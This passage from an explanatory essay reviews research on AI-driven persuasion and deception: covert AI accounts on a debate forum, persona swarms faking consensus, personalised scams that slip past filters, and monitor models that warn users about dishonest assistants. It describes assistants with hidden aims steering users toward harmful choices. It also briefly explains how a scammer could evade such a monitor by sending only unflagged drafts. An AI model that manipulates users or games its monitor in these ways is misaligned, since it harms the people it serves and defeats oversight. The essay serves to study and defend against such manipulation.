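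Users of this forum can award a symbol called a delta to a comment that changes their view. According to the abstract, the AI's comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments did. In one version, another model first inferred details such as age, gender and politics from each user's earlier posts. This personalized version did only about as well as a generic one, which fits the mixed results of experiments on microtargeting.

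The comparison with humans is rough because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to human or AI replies, and because a delta is a public gesture rather than a measurement of opinion. Everyone who posts on the forum has also asked for counterarguments, so the accounts didn't have to win their attention first. The results can't show how the same accounts would have done among people who hadn't asked.

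The episode does show that AI accounts with invented life stories could argue with the public for months without the community exposing them. The researchers told the moderators about the accounts, which propagandists would not have done. This is the strongest evidence that there may be other cases nobody has detected.

Kalla's experiment limits what we can conclude from that. It measured covert influence directly, rather than relying on someone to discover it, and found very little. Anyone who argues for the larger threat therefore has to explain why other forms of covert influence would work better than a single chatbot that can exert influence only when its topic comes up.

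### Manufacturing agreement

AI could supply the social proof that private conversations lack. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of groups of AI agents that coordinate, join online communities and create a false impression of consensus. The agents would imitate how people behave in groups and adapt as they went.

Suppose a resident asks in a neighbourhood forum whether the tram is worth the money. One persona, posing as a nurse, says the tram would shorten her commute. Another says he opposed the last tram line but now uses it every day. A third disagrees mildly and is then persuaded. The campaign thus combines the tailored answer a chatbot can give with the appearance of agreement among neighbours that several posters can create.

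*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) applies the idea to Africa. In its scenario, the agents map a community's social networks, identify influential accounts, and write messages to suit particular ethnic, religious or regional identities. Each persona would combine several cues of group membership, since language alone might not be enough. According to the paper, the main danger is that a view could be made to seem widely held and locally grounded, rather than the volume of false content.

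Both papers describe a possible threat but don't measure its effect on people's opinions. Some of the tactics involved already work. The operators of the dating apps that Anthropic investigated mixed thousands of AI personas with real people to make the personas more convincing. The Reddit accounts gained credibility from invented experiences, although they didn't pose as a crowd in agreement.

Sceptics can reply that a fake crowd, like a single chatbot, needs an audience. Tadepalli mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chip company Nvidia sell to China, but doubts that a slogan from an unknown account has ever changed anyone's mind. In 2024, operators had already tried to fake agreement by having ChatGPT reply to their own posts, and hardly anyone saw it.

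Their accounts mostly talked to each other, whereas the personas in the scenarios above join communities where people already read one another's posts. The personas would have to earn acceptance there over weeks or months, which used to take too much labour to do on a large scale. An experiment could test whether this works by inviting volunteers to join a discussion site, telling them that some members may be AI, and varying how many of the personas agree. The volunteers would be more suspicious than ordinary users, so the result would probably understate the effect of a real swarm, but avoiding that problem would mean experimenting on people without their knowledge, as the Zurich team did.

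## Why adaptive deception is hard to detect and what protects people

Many defences against deception depend on the same false message reaching many people, because the first few to notice it is false can warn the rest. If an AI writes a different message to each person, each of them has to notice the deception without that warning.

### Filters, warnings and fact-checks

A simple spam filter blocks messages that match ones people have already reported. Suppose a scammer sends the same message to a million people, one reader in a thousand reports it, and the filter blocks a text after ten reports. The filter receives the tenth report after about 10,000 deliveries and blocks the remaining 990,000 messages. If a model words every message differently, readers still send about 1,000 reports, but each report is about a different text, so no text reaches ten reports and the filter blocks nothing.

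A better filter compares meaning instead of wording, so it could recognise an offer of free garden furniture written in a thousand different ways. The scammer can then vary the story too, or open with something harmless, such as asking how someone's week is going. A filter can hardly block every message like that from a stranger.

Public warnings usually describe a script, such as a caller who claims to be a grandson in trouble. They help people who hear that story, but not someone whom a scammer has befriended over three weeks of conversation about gardening. A person who has memorised one script may feel reassured when a conversation doesn't follow it. If the target says "I've read about this scam", an AI model can also invent a reply that a fixed script wouldn't contain.

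Fact-checkers need to see a claim, check it, and get the correction to the people who heard it. This is fairly easy with a campaign poster, and one correction serves the whole town. A chatbot that makes 25 claims in each of 1,000 private conversations could produce 25,000 different claims, each heard by one voter. Software can check that many, as it did in the 19-model study, but those researchers had every transcript. Outside an experiment, usually only the chatbot's operator and the voter have the transcript, and the voter doesn't know which parts to doubt.

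### What a scammer can't easily vary

A scammer can easily change the story, but new bank accounts are harder to get. Suppose one victim in five tells the bank, and the bank freezes an account after three reports. The account will receive about 15 payments before the bank freezes it, whether the victims heard one story or 15. Victims often take weeks to realise what has happened, so the real number could be much higher. Scammers who take cryptocurrency can easily create new addresses, but most victims still have to move money out of a bank first, and the bank can ask why they are moving it.

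User accounts and phone numbers also link conversations that look unrelated. The millions of messages from the fake dating studio, for example, all came through a little over 20 apps. Timing is weaker evidence. An account that instantly writes long replies at all hours probably isn't one person, but a scammer can easily add delays. Researchers did this to match an AI's pace to human debaters'.

The final request may be the most useful thing for an ordinary person to watch. A scammer can tell any story but must eventually ask for money, a password or access to a device. A rule such as "never pay a stranger before delivery" works whatever the story. The guarded buyer in the furniture tests made an exception for sellers who seemed traceable, which is how the Kimi sellers got paid. Applying the rule without exceptions would have stopped them, though the buyer would also have lost an occasional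 honest seller.

Political persuasion often has no final request, because its only aim is to change someone's opinion. An adviser with a hidden aim does ask for something, but buying a recommended product looks normal. The direction of the advice stays the same from one customer to the next. A single customer can't see that the adviser recommends the same overpriced fund to everybody, but someone who compares many conversations can, as the tests of customer service models showed.

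### Labels that identify an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether knowing this protects people (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026).

In one study, 1,500 UK adults chatted with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, chosen because AI had previously been persuasive on those policies. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent card and banner identifying the content as AI-generated. A third group saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of supplying facts, and the order to hide its goal.

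| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, apparently because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, at least 98% said so afterwards, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. A label would probably matter more when the deception is about identity. The volunteers who trusted an AI "friend" for a week, for example, believed they were writing to a person.

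Labeling written messages as AI-generated has also done little to make them less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy. Some saw a label saying an AI wrote it, some saw a label saying a human expert did, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 92% of the people who saw a label believed it, the labels had no significant effect on persuasion. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports a similar result for a misleading text about economics, which influenced people whether they thought the source was a human or an AI.

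An AI label can also make accurate texts less credible, as Lin and Zhang found in an experiment on science writing with 433 people.

Disclosing the chatbot's aim worked much better, cutting the shift by about half. People who knew the aim reported arguing back more, though they didn't leave the conversation sooner. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. Operators therefore have a good reason not to disclose their aim unless the law requires it, and criminals would ignore such a law.

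### Warnings about persuasion

A general warning doesn't need the operator's cooperation, because a school, a browser or a newspaper could give it. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested one on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. Just before talking to a model that would argue against their views, some participants read a short paragraph with these points:

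- LLMs can sound confident and persuasive, but their answers aren't always accurate or balanced.
- They sometimes make honest mistakes, but can also "have motives beyond just providing accurate information".
- People can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.
- They may present information selectively and emphasise one side of an issue.

Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). It had no significant effect on their trust in generative AI overall. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the model would take added no detectable protection. A general suspicion that a chatbot might have a motive may be enough to make people read its arguments differently.

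The 48% figure depends on how the results are combined. In points, the warning reduced the change by 2.06, while people without a warning moved by 8.42 on average, so the reduction would be about a quarter. This comparison is rough because the 8.42 has a confidence interval from 0.50 to 16.34 and the two averages weight the topics differently. But it suggests that the warning may have removed less than half of the effect where the model was most persuasive.

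Nobody knows how long the protection lasts. Participants read the warning just before the conversation and gave their opinions right after. People may forget the warning within a couple of months, or stop noticing it if it appears above every chat. Orchinik and Rand also didn't test whether the warning weakens honest persuasion, such as a chatbot's accurate case against a conspiracy theory.

Flattery may be harder to resist than argument. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some of them saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those people trusted the chatbot slightly less and found it less objective, but felt just as understood. The warning didn't reliably make them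 less sure they were in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends.

The paper's title slightly overstates its results. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter. The confidence intervals for the two explicit warnings include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20 standard deviations in people's belief that they were in the right, so either warning could have had an effect large enough to matter. Still, people warned about flattery kept most of the confidence it gave them, perhaps because they were happy to believe the flattery.

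### A second AI that watches the conversation

A warning is more useful if it comes at the right moment. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) gave 488 people an adviser with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering them towards risky decisions when they asked about managing money. For about half of them, the screen marked manipulative replies from the third one onwards. They could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase and the motive behind it.

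These marks reduced the average shift in beliefs towards the adviser's aim by 78%, from 15.3 points to 3.3. People who saw the marks challenged the adviser's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages. More often, they disputed what it said or asked it for something more specific.

This result shows what near-perfect detection could achieve, because the interface read each tactic from the adviser's own plan, which a real manipulator wouldn't share. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier's agreement with them was close to chance, at 0.01 to 0.11. The experiment had no honest adviser, so it can't show how often such marks would put people off good advice.

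Manipulation is easier to detect from text when it is crude. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot that manipulated them at set points. In one case, the chatbot gave an expensive, poorly rated hotel several warm sentences and a better one a single flat sentence. Two people who labelled a sample of the replies agreed 91% of the time on whether a reply was manipulative.

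A separate model read each exchange, and a cartoon dog barked when the model detected manipulation. With this alert, participants followed 53.7% of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7% without any help. When they also had to write a reply to the dog before continuing, they followed 63.0%, which was not distinguishable from either figure. Explaining the tactics beforehand had no significant effect, but with about 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

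Participants could also flag suspicious replies, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. The alert reduced compliance without making people flag more replies, so noticing manipulation and resisting it seem to be partly separate. A company that relied on user complaints could therefore miss most of its assistant's manipulation.

### The warden experiment

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested both dishonest and honest assistants. Their "warden" is a second model that reads the conversation, but not the assistant's private reasoning. It can advise the user privately but can't block or change anything. They used an ordinary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to watch a newer and more capable one, Gemini 3 Flash.

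Each of 120 participants went through four scenarios, two with a dishonest assistant and two with an honest one. About half the participants had a warden.

| Scenario | What the dishonest assistant wanted | Fall in its success rate with a warden (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 |
| Website project | Access to all of the user's personal files | 39 |
| Board meeting | A risky strategy with a worse expected result | 38 |
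| Investment | A fund that paid the broker a high fee | 45 |

Overall, dishonest assistants succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The result for hiring, taken by itself, could be due to chance. A weaker effect there would make sense, because choosing between candidates is a matter of judgement. In the website project, the warden could object to the request itself, because nobody needs access to all of a person's files to build a simple website.

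One of the two dishonest assistants had access to each participant's personality scores and answers about chatbots, programming and investing. This information made no significant difference in any scenario. The estimates ranged from 18.8 points worse in hiring to 20.1 points better in the board meeting, so the experiment was too small to rule out a useful advantage. But a profile also didn't help in thousands of simulated conversations in which models played the users.

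The warden also raised false alarms. It warned a user that an honest broker was steering them when the broker had recommended the best fund, and it described an honest colleague's comments about a candidate's weaknesses as an attempt to undermine the user's choice. Honest assistants' success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. Some of these cases did little damage, because users who refused access to a website folder typically offered to send the necessary files instead.

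Half the assistants in the experiment were dishonest, which is presumably far more than people usually meet. Let m be the share of conversations that are manipulative. If a bad decision costs the same in either kind of conversation, a warden does more good than harm when:

35.0 × m > 8.6 × (1 − m)

This is true when m is above about 20%. If giving in to a manipulator does ten times as much harm as rejecting good advice, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. A warden may therefore suit large transfers of money and conversations with strangers better than everyday questions to an assistant.

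A warden can help even if it is less capable than the model it watches. In the simulations, dishonest models succeeded 34.7% of the time with no warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as themselves. Manipulators succeeded 23 percentage points more often when the warden could only announce a risk without explaining it. Simulated users followed the warden much more closely than people did, so these figures are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how much they would help people.

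None of the dishonest assistants tried to get past the warden. A scammer could run the same model privately, have the persuader draft a dozen replies, and send only those the model didn't flag. The reward model in the 19-model study picked the most persuasive drafts in a similar way. A warden that checks the request against independent facts, such as a fund's fees, would be harder to evade than one that looks for manipulative wording.

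### How developers treat manipulation

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a framework for severe risks from their models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers harmful manipulation as well as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. A model reaches the "critical capability level" for manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that it could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model, the company has to decide that its safeguards, such as further training and monitoring, have made the remaining risk acceptable.

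Google DeepMind calls this level exploratory and expects it may change substantially. It recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model, partly because manipulation causes harm slowly and society has ways to defend itself. That reasoning depends on how well those defences work. So far, AI labels have done little, and wardens also discourage people from following good advice.

Testing for the level is also difficult. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that in the company's manipulation experiments, a model's success in one area, such as finance, didn't predict its success in another. A reassuring result on food supplements therefore can't show that a model is safe for investment advice.

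OpenAI took a different approach in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risks covered by its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the removal. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research organisation, suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

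The investigations have continued, and in 2026 they exposed the Russian and Iranian influence operations. But investigations start after someone has misused a model, unlike capability tests, which can happen before release.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July provides for risk reports and external review of them. Anthropic also investigates misuse, as it did with the fake dating apps.

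None of these policies can control a model after someone has downloaded and altered it, and open models were the ones that worked in the tests of automated romance scams.

### Whether the rules reach true statements

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique is meant to appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or does so. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, with a similar harm requirement.

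The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. This risk includes persuasion and personalised targeting as well as deception, so manipulation can count even if it involves no false statements. But the risk is limited to manipulation of large populations and important decision-makers, and the code applies to the companies that develop the models, not to every business that uses one.

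These rules might fall short in a case like this invented one. An investment firm tells its assistant to promote a fund with high fees. A 60-year-old nurse mentions that she worries about outliving her savings. The assistant tells her, truthfully, that the fund has done well and that many people her age hold it. It brings up her worry several times but never mentions a cheaper fund that would suit her just as well. She invests and pays $400 a year more than she needed to.

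The assistant has told the nurse that it is an AI, so the firm has complied with Article 50. A rule against false statements wouldn't apply to the conversation either. The nurse falsely believes that the assistant is trying to find the best fund for her, but a rule against deception would cover this only if it included deception about the speaker's aim.

If the firm instructed the assistant to play on customers' worries, a regulator who can read those instructions can easily prove intent. But the assistant might have learned to do this without being told, because it was rewarded for sales, just as the models trained on simulated users' approval learned to single out susceptible users. The words "aim or effect" in the AI Act could cover such a case, but "purposefully manipulative" may lead a court to consider intent anyway.

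The requirement of significant harm could be the hardest to meet. Losing $400 a year may not count as significant for one nurse. If 100,000 customers make the same choice, they lose $40 million a year together, so the finding may depend largely on whether a regulator considers their losses as a whole. The requirement is even harder to meet for political persuasion, because a changed opinion doesn't obviously harm the person who holds it.

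A ban on all persuasive uses of personal facts would be too broad, because it would also stop a clinic's model from telling Maria about a pharmacy on her street. King counts persuasion as beneficial when it uses facts to help people choose in their own interest, which the clinic's model does and the nurse's assistant doesn't.

Requiring the firm to disclose its aim would avoid many of these difficulties. The nurse would read that the assistant was meant to promote this fund, and nobody would have to prove a lie, an intention or a particular amount of harm. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to the EU's rules on political advertising as a model. Those rules don't cover chatbots, but they require advertisers to name the sponsor and, when they use personal data for targeting, to explain the main criteria.

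A firm could still describe its aim misleadingly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. An auditor could send in test customers with different ages, savings and worries, and check whether the assistant recommended the same fund to all of them.
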